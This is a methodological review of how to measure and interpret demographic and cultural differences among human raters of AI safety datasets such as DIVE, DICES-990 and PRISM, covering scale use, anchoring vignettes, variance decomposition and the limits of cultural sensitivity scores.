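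Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, but not for every group. If most groups are alike and one is truly unusual, the model shrinks that group's difference as if it were mostly noise. In the example above, a group with a true deviation of 0.6 would have an estimated deviation of 0.18 on average. A developer could conclude that the group has no special concerns. Adding information to the model can reduce the problem, for example by pulling the estimate for Black women towards one based on Black raters and women instead of towards the overall average.

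Partially pooling the groups seems better for a search through many of them, because it gives every group an estimate and an interval instead of sorting them into significant and not significant. Corrections are better suited to a short list of planned tests that need a yes-or-no result. When a search turns up a promising group, the safest next step is to test it on new raters. A study testing three such groups for a difference of half a standard deviation, with Bonferroni's correction and 400 other raters for comparison, would need about 47 people from each group.

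Homan and colleagues recommend that studies with limited budgets use more raters and give each of them fewer conversations. In DICES-350, 104 raters supplied 36,400 overall ratings. The same number could have come from 728 people rating 50 conversations each, or about 73 people in each of ten groups. With groups of that size, the smallest gap a study can detect between two groups is about half a standard deviation, compared with one and a quarter for groups of 11.

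## Whether groups use the rating scale in the same way

Even a precisely estimated gap may arise only because the two groups use the rating scale differently. In *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) studied this problem by examining whether each group's scores in the DIVE image ratings rise consistently as the images become more severe.

### Severity, perception and cut points

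Mishra and colleagues start from a model of how a score comes about. Image i has a true severity V_i, which nobody can observe. Rater j perceives it through a personal function:

R_ij = F(V_i, b_j)

Here b_j is rater j's tendency to see images as more or less severe. As in the ordered probit model, cut points turn perceived severity, R_ij, into a score, but each rater has their own cut points. Rater j gives image i a score of at least k when R_ij exceeds t_jk. Expert raters, who follow written guidelines, have only one cut point, between safe and unsafe.

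In the simplest version, perceived severity is V_i + b_j, so a rater gives a score of at least k when V_i + b_j > t_jk, or equivalently when V_i > t_jk − b_j. We can therefore estimate only the difference between the cut point and the tendency from the ratings. A rater who finds every image half a unit worse gives exactly the same scores as one who sees the images like everyone else but sets every cut point half a unit lower. The same is true of groups, so separating judgement from scale use requires either outside information or an assumption.

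### Two measures of responsiveness

Mishra and colleagues don't try to separate the two. They measure how well a group's scores S track severity, which they call responsiveness, through two properties. Stochastic ordering means that a higher score always goes with a higher chance that the severity exceeds any given threshold t:

P(V > t | S = s₁) ≥ P(V > t | S = s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂

Discrimination means that images above the threshold are more likely than images below it to receive a score of at least s:

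P(S ≥ s | V > t) ≥ P(S ≥ s | V ≤ t)

A rater whose scores follow the order of severity also discriminates between severe and mild images. But a rater can discriminate between them overall even if the images they score 3 are no worse than those they score 2.

We cannot observe severity, so we use the experts' votes of "safe" or "unsafe" in its place. The table shows invented scores from one group for 100 images, with one invented expert vote per image. For each score, precision is the share of images with that score that an expert called unsafe.

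| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe images | 20 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsafe images | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Monotonic Precision Area (MPA) measures ordering. For each score, the analyst subtracts each lower score's precision from that score's precision and adds up the differences. If precision falls somewhere along the scale, the analyst first replaces the lower value with the highest value reached so far. Score 1 contributes 0.20, score 2 contributes 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, score 3 contributes 1.15 and score 4 contributes 1.35. The total is 3.10. Dividing it by 6, the largest total possible with five categories, gives an MPA of 0.52.

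Weighted Recall Area (WRA) measures discrimination. For each score, the analyst multiplies the share of unsafe images with exactly that score by the share of safe images with a lower one:

0.16 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.84 + 0.24 × 0.94 = 0.67

This is the chance that a random unsafe image scores higher than a random safe one. It is the probability of superiority, except that ties count as zero instead of half. Counting them as half would give 0.75. Mishra and colleagues combine the two metrics with a harmonic mean, here 0.58, which is low if either metric is low.

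They argue that familiar measures such as Kendall's rank correlation miss poor ordering. In one of their simulations, raters gave mild items a 0 and severe items a random score above 0. MPA fell sharply, while WRA and the familiar measures hardly changed.

However, both metrics also depend on how a group uses the scale. Suppose a second group has the same opinion of all 100 images as the first but scores each one point lower, except that 0s stay at 0, so it never uses 4. Its MPA is only 0.30 and its WRA is 0.61. Scale use affects WRA even when scores are random. Someone who picks all five scores equally often gets 0.40, and someone who picks 0 for 60% of images and the other four scores equally often gets 0.30. Mishra and colleagues list an unused part of the scale as a possible cause of low MPA, and advise checking the distribution of scores.

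### Results by group

For each image, the analysis uses each group's most common score. The table compares these scores with the votes of DIVE's five experts.

| Group | Sexual: MPA | WRA | Violent: MPA | WRA | Bias: MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
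| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Women | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Men | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Ages 18–27 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Ages 28–43 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Ages 44 and over | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

MPA varies more between types of harm than between groups. Mishra and colleagues think this is because bias is harder to judge objectively. Disagreement among the experts could also lower MPA. If four experts vote one way on every image and one votes the other way, even a group that sorts the images perfectly gets an MPA of only 0.6, because precision can't go below 0.2 or above 0.8. On average, 4.09 of the five experts agreed. If the experts disagreed more often about bias, every group would seem less responsive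 to it.

Latinx raters have the lowest MPA for sexual images. When Mishra and colleagues divided the raters by ethnicity, age and gender together, the Latinx and East Asian subgroups had the lowest MPA overall, although their WRA was similar to the others'. These raters apparently separate safe from unsafe images about as well as the others, but their intermediate scores agree less with the experts' votes. They may grade severity differently or use the categories differently.

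Some of the paper's explanations rest on very small differences. Mishra and colleagues say that Latinx and Black raters are the most responsive to bias, perhaps because the experts' guidelines reflect these groups' experiences. But the harmonic mean for bias is 0.296 for Black raters and 0.294 for White raters, and Black raters have the lowest WRA of the five ethnic groups.

The reported confidence intervals, all within ±0.01, also look too narrow. Suppose the 300 sexual images were spread evenly over the five scores, and the share of experts voting "unsafe" had a standard deviation of 0.3 among images with the same score. The choice of images alone would then give MPA a standard error of about 0.04. Two groups that rate the same images share some of this error, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between women and men is still weak evidence of a real difference. The difference of 0.11 between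 White and Latinx raters deserves more attention.

The most common score within each ethnic group is also noisier, because about six people from each group rated each image, compared with about 16 women and 16 men. This may be why MPA on bias averages 0.20 for the ethnic groups and 0.24 for women and men.

The results also depend on the reference for severity. An analyst can replace the experts with all the crowd raters outside the group being studied, converting their scores to "safe" or "unsafe" at a chosen cutoff. Black raters then become the least responsive ethnic group. Against the experts' votes, they ranked second of five for sexual images, third for violence and second for bias by the harmonic mean. This fits the earlier finding that Black raters in DIVE agree unusually little with raters outside their group. Responsiveness here means agreement with a reference, so a low value doesn't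 show that a group rates carelessly. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the metrics to recruit highly responsive raters, but that would favour groups whose views of harm already match the reference.

### Response styles

Survey researchers have long studied response styles, which are habits of answering that are partly independent of the question. People with an extreme style prefer the ends of the scale, and people with a middle style avoid them. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with a statement whatever it says.

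These habits vary between groups. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values in Europe, cites evidence that agreeing is more common among older and less educated people, and more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of research in the United States, links all three styles to collectivist cultures and warns that five-point scales are not equivalent across ethnic groups. The evidence here on gender is second-hand. *Relationships between personality traits and attitudes toward the sense of smell* cites earlier work in which women and younger people chose extreme categories more often than men and older people.

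Individual differences in extreme responding seem to be almost universal. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,457 datasets from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students, each containing one country's answers to one set of four-category questions in one year. In every dataset, at least one of their models that included an extreme response style fitted better than the model without one. This doesn't show that countries or genders differ, and teenagers answering a school questionnaire may behave differently from paid raters. Schoenmakers and colleagues also point out that there is no neutral amount of extreme responding, so researchers can only detect that some people do it more than others.

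The agreeing style matters most when a study asks raters whether they agree that an answer is harmful. A scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful" doesn't ask for agreement, but an extreme style can still distort the ratings. Suppose 60% of group A score a fairly mild image 1 on a 0-to-4 scale, 20% score it 2 and 20% score it 3, for a mean of 1.6. Group B has the same judgements, but its extreme style turns half of the 1s into 0s and half of the 3s into 4s, so its mean is 1.4. If the proportions of 1s and 3s are swapped for a more severe image, group A averages 2.4 and group B 2.6. An analyst would probably conclude that group B is more tolerant of mild images and stricter about severe ones. An ordinal model with a separate spread for each group doesn't solve this, because it can't distinguish a group that is more divided from one that uses the ends of the scale more.

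### Testing for invariance

Comparing groups properly requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying judgement choose the same category whatever their group:

P(score = k | judgement, group) = P(score = k | judgement)

If a study asks several questions about the same thing, researchers can use factor analysis to test whether groups use the scale in the same way. Factor analysis models the answers as reflections of a shared latent variable. Researchers fit the model to both groups and add three restrictions one at a time. The same questions must belong together in both groups, each question must be as strongly related to the latent variable in one group as in the other, and people with the same latent value must give the same average answer in both groups. For ordinal questions, the last restriction means equal cut points. If a restriction makes the fit clearly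 worse, that form of invariance fails. Group means can be compared only if all three restrictions hold.

Most rating studies ask only one or two questions about each output, but the outputs themselves can take the place of questions. Differential item functioning occurs when people who are equal on the underlying trait, but belong to different groups, answer a particular item differently. The term comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that one group finds harder than an equally able group does. For ratings of AI images, a common test fits this regression to each image:

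log odds of a score of at least k = a_k + b × severity + c × group + d × severity × group

Severity is how harshly the rater scores all the other images. If c differs from zero, one group rates this image higher than equally severe members of the other group do. If d differs from zero, the gap between the groups depends on severity. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* proposes changes to such tests because response styles can distort their results.

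The test can find individual images that groups rate unusually, but it can't detect a shift that affects every image equally. Suppose women score all images 0.3 points higher than men, only because their cut points are lower. The test compares women and men with the same overall severity, so the shift disappears and no image stands out. The test therefore can't explain an overall gap between groups, which is what most studies report.

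Asking raters the same question twice doesn't show whether they understand it the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be consistent while answering a different question. The paper argues that if raters disagree because they have different values, developers may want to personalise the model, but if they read the question differently, researchers should fix the question.

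Another approach compares each rater with themselves. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used a corpus in which about 10,000 people had rated 50,000 social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts how likely a rater is to choose category k over the one below it:

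log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = hatefulness of comment − difficulty of question − severity of rater − difficulty of category

In this model, raters with high severity give lower hate scores because they require more before calling a comment hateful. Sachdeva and colleagues estimated each rater's severity separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. A general habit of giving high scores can't explain this contrast, because it would affect both estimates equally. However, the difference between the two estimates varied widely among raters in both groups, and we can't tell from this method whether Black and white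 raters differ in overall severity.

The model estimates differences in severity, but it can't show whether raters use the scale differently or differ in their sensitivity to potential harm. Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because there is no true score from which a rater could deviate. *VetScore* (2026), which fits a similar model to harm ratings of AI answers about veterinary medicine, finds that raters' cut points differ systematically and concludes that they use the scale differently, but it also describes severity as sensitivity to potential harm. More elaborate models exist, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that collecting a single item from each rater for each subject limits the information available for modelling rater effects.

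### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed measuring scale use directly. Respondents rate themselves and several invented people described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in how people rate them should come from how they use the scale.

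If raters in an image study answer "how harmful is this to you?", the study could include two vignettes. In the mild one, Alex sees a picture, feels uneasy for a moment and forgets it. In the severe one, Alex sees a picture and sleeps badly for a week. Raters score how harmful each picture was to Alex on the same 0-to-4 scale they use for their own reactions. The scores below are invented examples for a typical member of each group.

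| | Mild vignette | Severe vignette | Image | Position relative to the vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 3 | 2 | Between them |
| Group B | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between them |
| Group C | 1 | 3 | 3 | Equal to the severe one |

Groups A and B score the image a full point apart, but both judge it worse than a moment's unease and less bad than a week of poor sleep. Group C gives the image the same score as group B but judges it as bad as the week of poor sleep. To analyse such data, King and colleagues recode each answer by its position relative to the vignettes: 1 for below the mild vignette, 2 for equal to it, 3 for between the two, 4 for equal to the severe one and 5 for above it. Groups A and B get a 3 and group C gets a 4. The recoded values are ordinal, and they are less informative for people who give both vignettes the same score.

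King and colleagues tried the method by asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. The correction reversed the order, because 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of a man in a vignette who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". King and colleagues had no independent measure of influence to check the result against, but the corrected order fits what they knew about the two political systems.

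They also developed an ordered probit model in which the cut points can differ between groups. The model attributes group differences on the vignettes to the cut points, and any remaining gap on the main question to judgement. Only a random subsample has to rate the vignettes, which keeps the cost down. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* adds methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

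### When a correction removes a real difference

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the categories in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. A rater who thinks of Alex as fragile might violate this assumption. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the situation in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. If group B's members imagine a worse week than group A's, their higher score for the severe vignette reflects a different reading of the text, but the correction will treat it as a difference in scale use. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, say that real surveys often violate these assumptions, and they tested pictures as a replacement for text.

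Pictures would be risky anchors for harm ratings. Suppose an image study used two photographs of injuries as anchors, and group B really finds injuries more upsetting. Group B would rate both the anchors and the other violent images higher, so the correction would remove the gap the study was trying to measure. Vignettes about a person's reaction avoid some of this problem because they state how upset the person was.

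Many analysts standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Every rater's average is then zero, and so is every group's. DIVE's gender gap of 0.23 would disappear whether it came from differences in judgement or in use of the scale. If raters saw different images, standardising would also remove differences that came from the images. Standardising is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of image each group finds relatively worse, but it can't show that the groups agree overall.

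Scale use may also express values. Two people might expect an image to cause the same distress, but one might call it completely harmful because they believe any avoidable distress is unacceptable. A vignette correction would treat this as a low cut point and remove the difference between their ratings. That is appropriate if the study is meant to measure how much distress images cause. But if a developer is using the ratings to decide which images to hide, the correction removes part of what raters were supposed to contribute. The advice from Ghafouri and colleagues is also harder to apply here, since a difference in how people read "harmful" can be a difference in values.

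### Studies without anchors

Few existing datasets include vignettes, but researchers can still start by calculating how large a difference in scale use would be needed to explain a gap. DIVE's gender gap on the personal question would disappear if 23% of women's ratings were one category lower. Ratings of 0 can't go lower, so more than 23% of women's ratings above 0 would have to change. For the gap between Black and White raters to disappear, 43% of Black raters' ratings would have to move by one category.

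A second question on the same scale, such as DIVE's question about harm to others, can serve as a rough anchor. The gender gap was 0.09 on that question and 0.23 on the personal question. If women had lower cut points, the gap should have been about as large on both questions, or even smaller on the personal one, where scores are closer to zero. So a uniform shift in cut points probably doesn't explain the whole gap on the personal question. The same argument applies to the gap between Black and White raters, which is also much smaller on the question about harm to others. It holds only if people used the categories in the same way for both questions and didn't confuse the questions, and it doesn't rule out an extreme response style.

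Raters' written comments can show whether groups interpreted the same question differently. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 comments from DIVE's raters and found that some raters gave distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture as reasons for their harm scores. If one group did this more often than another, part of the difference between their scores would be about image quality. We can't tell from the comments how often this happened, because a third of the raters wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

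New studies can reduce this problem by also asking raters for a decision, such as whether a platform should hide the image, or by having them choose between two outputs, which avoids the scale altogether. A study with only scores can still report that women gave the same images higher harm scores than men did, but to claim that women perceived more harm, it needs evidence that both groups used the scale categories in the same way.

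## How much of the disagreement between raters demographics explain

Gender may account for very little of the disagreement between raters, even if women in DIVE really do judge the images more harmful than men do, because women differ from each other far more than the average woman differs from the average man. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* is the broadest attempt so far to measure how much such group differences contribute. Arkadiy Saakyan, Charvi Rastogi and Lora Aroyo searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that include both the raters' demographics and where they come from, and found only eight. Four are DIVE, DICES-990, PRISM and D3. In the other four, people judged hate speech (CREHate and NLPositionality), stereotypes in generated images (CulturalFrames) and how upsetting various harmful topics are (Severity).

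### Adding groups to the model

Saakyan and colleagues start with the multilevel model from the first section without its group effect, leaving only raters and items. One model then adds each rater's age, gender and, where the data include it, ethnicity. Another adds the rater's cultural zone instead, and a third adds both. The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries according to a worldwide survey of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Countries with similar values and history form a zone, which is why the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone. They assign raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence where the data include it, and otherwise by country of residence or nationality. The zone therefore describes values typical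 of a country, and nobody asked the raters about their own.

To check whether the added groups improve a model, the researchers use a likelihood-ratio test. The log-likelihood measures how probable a fitted model makes the observed ratings, and the test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model)

For DIVE, adding cultural zones to the base model takes seven more coefficients and raises the log-likelihood from −42,324.1 to −42,313.3, which gives a statistic of about 21.5. Seven useless coefficients would give 7 on average, and a value of 21.5 or more only 0.3% of the time. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) makes a similar comparison with a fixed penalty for complexity:

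AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

A lower AIC is better. Here the seven coefficients add a penalty of 14 but reduce the fit term by 21.5, so the AIC falls by 7.5. Age, gender and ethnicity also take seven coefficients in DIVE, where they lower the AIC by 45.1.

Both measures grow with the number of raters, so neither shows how large the group differences are. Saakyan and colleagues measure that size by how much the rater variance falls when demographics are added to the model. In the base model, the rater deviations include everything that makes one person consistently more severe than another. Once the model includes gender, the gender coefficient captures the average difference between women and men, so the remaining deviations vary less. In DIVE, adding demographics reduces the rater variance by 8.9%, from about 0.36 to 0.33.

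Saakyan and colleagues use linear models for DIVE, D3, PRISM and Severity, and these models assume that scores are evenly spaced. They report that ordinal models gave the same results, although the ordinal models did not converge when rater and item deviations were as detailed as in the linear models. For the other four datasets, they use logistic models with two outcomes, harmful and not harmful.

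### About 1% of the total

After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, all except CulturalFrames and NLPositionality. Cultural zones also improved it in six, all except NLPositionality and CREHate. On average, demographics reduced rater variance by 5.25% and zones reduced it by 5.08%.

To get the share of total variance that demographics explain, we multiply the reduction by the raters' share of the total. We calculated the second and last columns of the table from the variances in the base models. For the logistic models, we used the standard residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

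| Dataset | Raters' share of total variance | Rater variance explained by demographics | Rater variance explained by cultural zones | Total variance explained by demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 21% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| CulturalFrames | 40% | 4.4% | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| PRISM | 38% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| DICES-990 | 42% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| NLPositionality | 8% | 10.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
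| D3 | 22% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| CREHate | 7% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Severity | 34% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

If raters account for a fifth of the total variance, as they roughly do in DIVE and D3, a 5.25% reduction in rater variance is about 1% of the total. The last column averages 1.2%. The total variance includes differences between items, which aren't disagreement between raters. Excluding them, demographics explain about 2.4% of the disagreement over the same image in DIVE.

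The D3 row has the smallest reduction from demographics, 0.8%, but its p-value is below 0.001 because it has more than 4,000 raters. NLPositionality has the largest reduction but no significant improvement in fit. If the 14 demographic coefficients in its model had no real effect, the test statistic would still be 14 on average. It was 22.5, so much of the apparent reduction is probably chance.

Excluding CulturalFrames lowers the average for cultural zones from 5.1% to 3.2%. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so a difference between zones may come from the images rather than the raters.

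Cultural zone and ethnicity also overlap. In DICES-990, Asian raters seem more likely than White raters to call a conversation harmful, with a coefficient of 0.87 on the log-odds scale. When the model also includes cultural zone, which in this dataset separates India from the United States, the Asian coefficient changes to −0.56 with an interval that includes zero, and the coefficient for India is 1.80. The apparent difference between ethnic groups was therefore mostly a difference between countries. Across the eight datasets, adding zones to a model with demographics reduces the remaining rater variance by 4.64% on average and improves the fit in six. In DIVE, zones add nothing beyond demographics.

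### How a small share can hide a large gap

A gap that explains only 1% of the variance may not be negligible, because the share explained depends on the square of the gap. For two groups of equal size, the share is the square of the correlation r from the section on DIVE, or d² / (d² + 4). A share of 1% therefore corresponds to a d of 0.2, about the size of DIVE's gender gap, and 5.25% of rater variance corresponds to a gap of 0.47 standard deviations between people. If a study reports only the share of variance, readers may dismiss a gap that they would take seriously if it were reported in points.

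The share also depends on how many people belong to a group. In PRISM, the eight Indigenous raters scored the models' replies about 12 points safer than White raters did on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for other characteristics. That is as large as the standard deviation between raters. But these eight people are 0.6% of the sample, so a gap of that size would explain only about 0.6% of the rater variance. (With so few people, the interval runs from 2 to 21 points.)

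An overall average can hide demographic effects that run in opposite directions in different groups. Women in D3 rate the posts only 0.03 points more offensive than men do on average, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.07. But when Saakyan and colleagues let the gender gap vary between cultural zones, women's ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in English-speaking countries and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Each gap is about 0.4 standard deviations between raters. D3 was the only dataset in which letting demographic effects vary by zone clearly improved the model. It is also the largest dataset and the only one balanced by age and gender within each zone, so the others may have had too little data to show such differences.

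A gap may also be limited to certain items. Suppose two equally large groups agree on 95% of items but differ by a full standard deviation on the remaining 5%. Group membership explains 20% of the variance on those items. Over all items, the average gap is 0.05 standard deviations, which explains 0.06% of the variance. None of the models in the reanalysis lets the effect of a rater's group vary from item to item, so disagreement of this kind ends up in the residual, and the figure of about 1% does not measure it.

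### Counting culturally sensitive items

Saakyan and colleagues look for such items with a separate method, the cultural sensitivity score, which they used to find the 123 images in DIVE mentioned earlier. They divide the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants at the zero points of its axes. A quadrant counts for an item if at least three of the quadrant's raters judged the item and those raters included more than one gender and more than one age group. In DIVE and Severity, they also had to include more than one ethnicity. On scales with several categories, almost any rating above the lowest counts as unsafe.

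If k of a quadrant's n raters call an item unsafe, the method assumes that the share of all such people who would do so, θ, follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. This is what results from treating every value of θ as equally likely before seeing the ratings. The probability that a majority in quadrant q would call the item unsafe is then

H_q = P(θ_q > 0.5)

and the sensitivity score is

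S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

where r, s and so on are the other valid quadrants. The score is the probability that a majority in q finds the item unsafe and majorities everywhere else find it safe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to an angry comment in D3 about the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries did. With only these two quadrants, H is 0.98 for the traditional one and 0.002 for the secular one, so the score is 0.98.

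About 10% of items across most of the datasets meet the definition of sensitive. They would have passed as safe if the study had left out the one quadrant that objected. The paper's conclusion describes this as missing about 10% of unsafe items, but the 10% is a share of all items, including safe ones. In DICES-990, the 130 sensitive conversations are 13% of the total. Probably at most 350 conversations had a majority against them in at least one of the dataset's two quadrants, and the 130 are at least 37% of those.

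Chance could inflate these counts considerably. Even if the same share of people in every quadrant would call an item unsafe, small samples will sometimes produce a majority in one quadrant and not in another. The table shows how often the method would count such an item as culturally sensitive.

| True share calling the item unsafe | Two quadrants, 5 ratings each | Two quadrants, 25 ratings each | Four quadrants, 5 ratings each |
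|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | below 0.1% | 9% |
| 30% | 19% | 3% | 9% |
| 40% | 27% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 31% | 2% |

With five ratings per quadrant, chance alone could produce a rate of about 10% if most items were moderately disputed. More ratings solve this problem for items that most people find safe, but not for evenly split ones, because even large samples from the same population will often fall on opposite sides of 50%. A score of 0.5 is also a lenient threshold, since it allows nearly even odds that the item isn't sensitive. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the average rate to 0.4%.

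The calculation also treats ratings as independent. A few severe raters who judge many of the same items could make their quadrant look sensitive on all of those items. The researchers could estimate how many items would look sensitive by chance by shuffling the quadrant labels among raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and counting again. They test other thresholds but don't report this check, and they describe the results as a rough estimate.

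In DICES-990, with about 52 ratings per conversation, 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations counted as unsafe only in the quadrant that contains India, and 23 only in the one that contains the United States. Chance would normally produce a more even split, so it is unlikely to explain everything. But the split could arise without any culturally specific content. If Indian raters are somewhat stricter about everything, or use "unsafe" more readily, a majority of them will object to many borderline conversations that just pass among Americans. The score can't distinguish these conversations from ones that offend one culture in particular.

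### Predicting individuals

Some researchers conclude from results like these that demographics are a poor proxy for how a person rates. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this by training a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual people's ratings. They combined five datasets from American raters: the safety ratings in DICES-350, and ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite or positive other texts were. The combined data held 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people. One version of the model was given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

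When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number did not meaningfully improve them further. For raters who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the gains from demographics in the first test came mainly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. The model had apparently used the unique profiles to identify individual raters and learned how each of them rates.

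Orlikowski and others (2023) also found that demographics added nothing to a model that already included each rater's identity. They connected this finding with the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for its members. In DIVE, for example, women are more severe than men by 0.44 standard deviations on average, but if we pick one woman and one man at random, the man will be the more severe rater about 38% of the time. Cultural zones carry the same risk, since they assign each rater the typical values of a country.

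Like the near tie between Homan and colleagues' models, the comparison with identification numbers is weak evidence, because demographics can add little once a model accounts for how severely each person rates. The test on new raters is more informative, but small group differences would also be expected to produce its result. If demographics explain 1% of the total variance, knowing every group average exactly would reduce the typical prediction error by only 0.5%. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect small effects in the data rather than language models' inability to learn them. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues with the opposite result, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and identification numbers made them worse.

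Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, reached a similar conclusion without predicting individuals. They fitted a logistic multilevel model to judgements of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist, with six annotators per tweet. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance, and the text of the tweet mattered far more. They call 8% a minor fraction, but it is several times the share in most of the safety datasets. For two groups of equal size, it would correspond to a d of 0.59. The model also gives more weight to annotators from rare demographic categories, so the estimate may depend heavily on a few people. The larger effect of the text is less surprising, because almost everyone will agree about the tweets that are plainly sexist or plainly not, however much groups differ over the rest.

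Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues, which compared female and male annotators across several language tasks and found few significant differences. This is evidence against a large gender gap in every task, but showing that the gaps are negligible would take an equivalence test. Women and men could also rate sexual or violent images differently even if their ratings don't differ in most language tasks.

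### Content about the rater's own group

Other researchers argue that demographics still matter, partly because some differences appear in ordinary material. In POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens published in 2023, older annotators rated texts as more polite than younger annotators did. Orlikowski and colleagues used POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings and found that demographics hardly helped to predict new raters' scores. These findings are compatible, because an age gap can be clear in the average of 25,042 politeness ratings and still be little help in predicting how one 60-year-old will rate one email.

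The stronger argument concerns content about the rater's own group. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic effects seem to be largest for such content, for example when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. They also cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues that found effects of race on judgements of offensiveness. That study deliberately selected texts about race and anti-Black content instead of offensive language in general. The hate speech study by Sachdeva and colleagues in the previous section fits this pattern, because the median Black rater was more sensitive to comments targeting Black people than to equally hateful ones targeting white people.

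If the effects are concentrated in this way, a general dataset will make them look small, because few of its items concern any particular group and the analysis averages those items with all the rest. The selected texts show that a gap can be large, but not how often a developer will encounter one.

### Data that could settle the question

Both sides accept that people within a group vary widely and that average differences between groups are usually small. Part of their disagreement is about what the ratings are for. A developer who wants to predict what one user will find harmful should collect examples of that user's judgements, because demographics are a poor substitute. But checking whether a filter lets through material that most Black users object to requires Black users' ratings of that material, even though race predicts individual ratings badly.

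The factual disagreement is whether group differences are small everywhere or large on a minority of items. A multilevel model could answer this if it let the group effect vary:

rating = average + (average group effect + item's own group effect) × group + rater deviation + item deviation + residual

The 1% share of variance is a fair summary of how little demographics matter if the difference between the two groups' ratings hardly varies from item to item. It is the wrong summary if that difference varies a lot and is largest on items about one of the groups.

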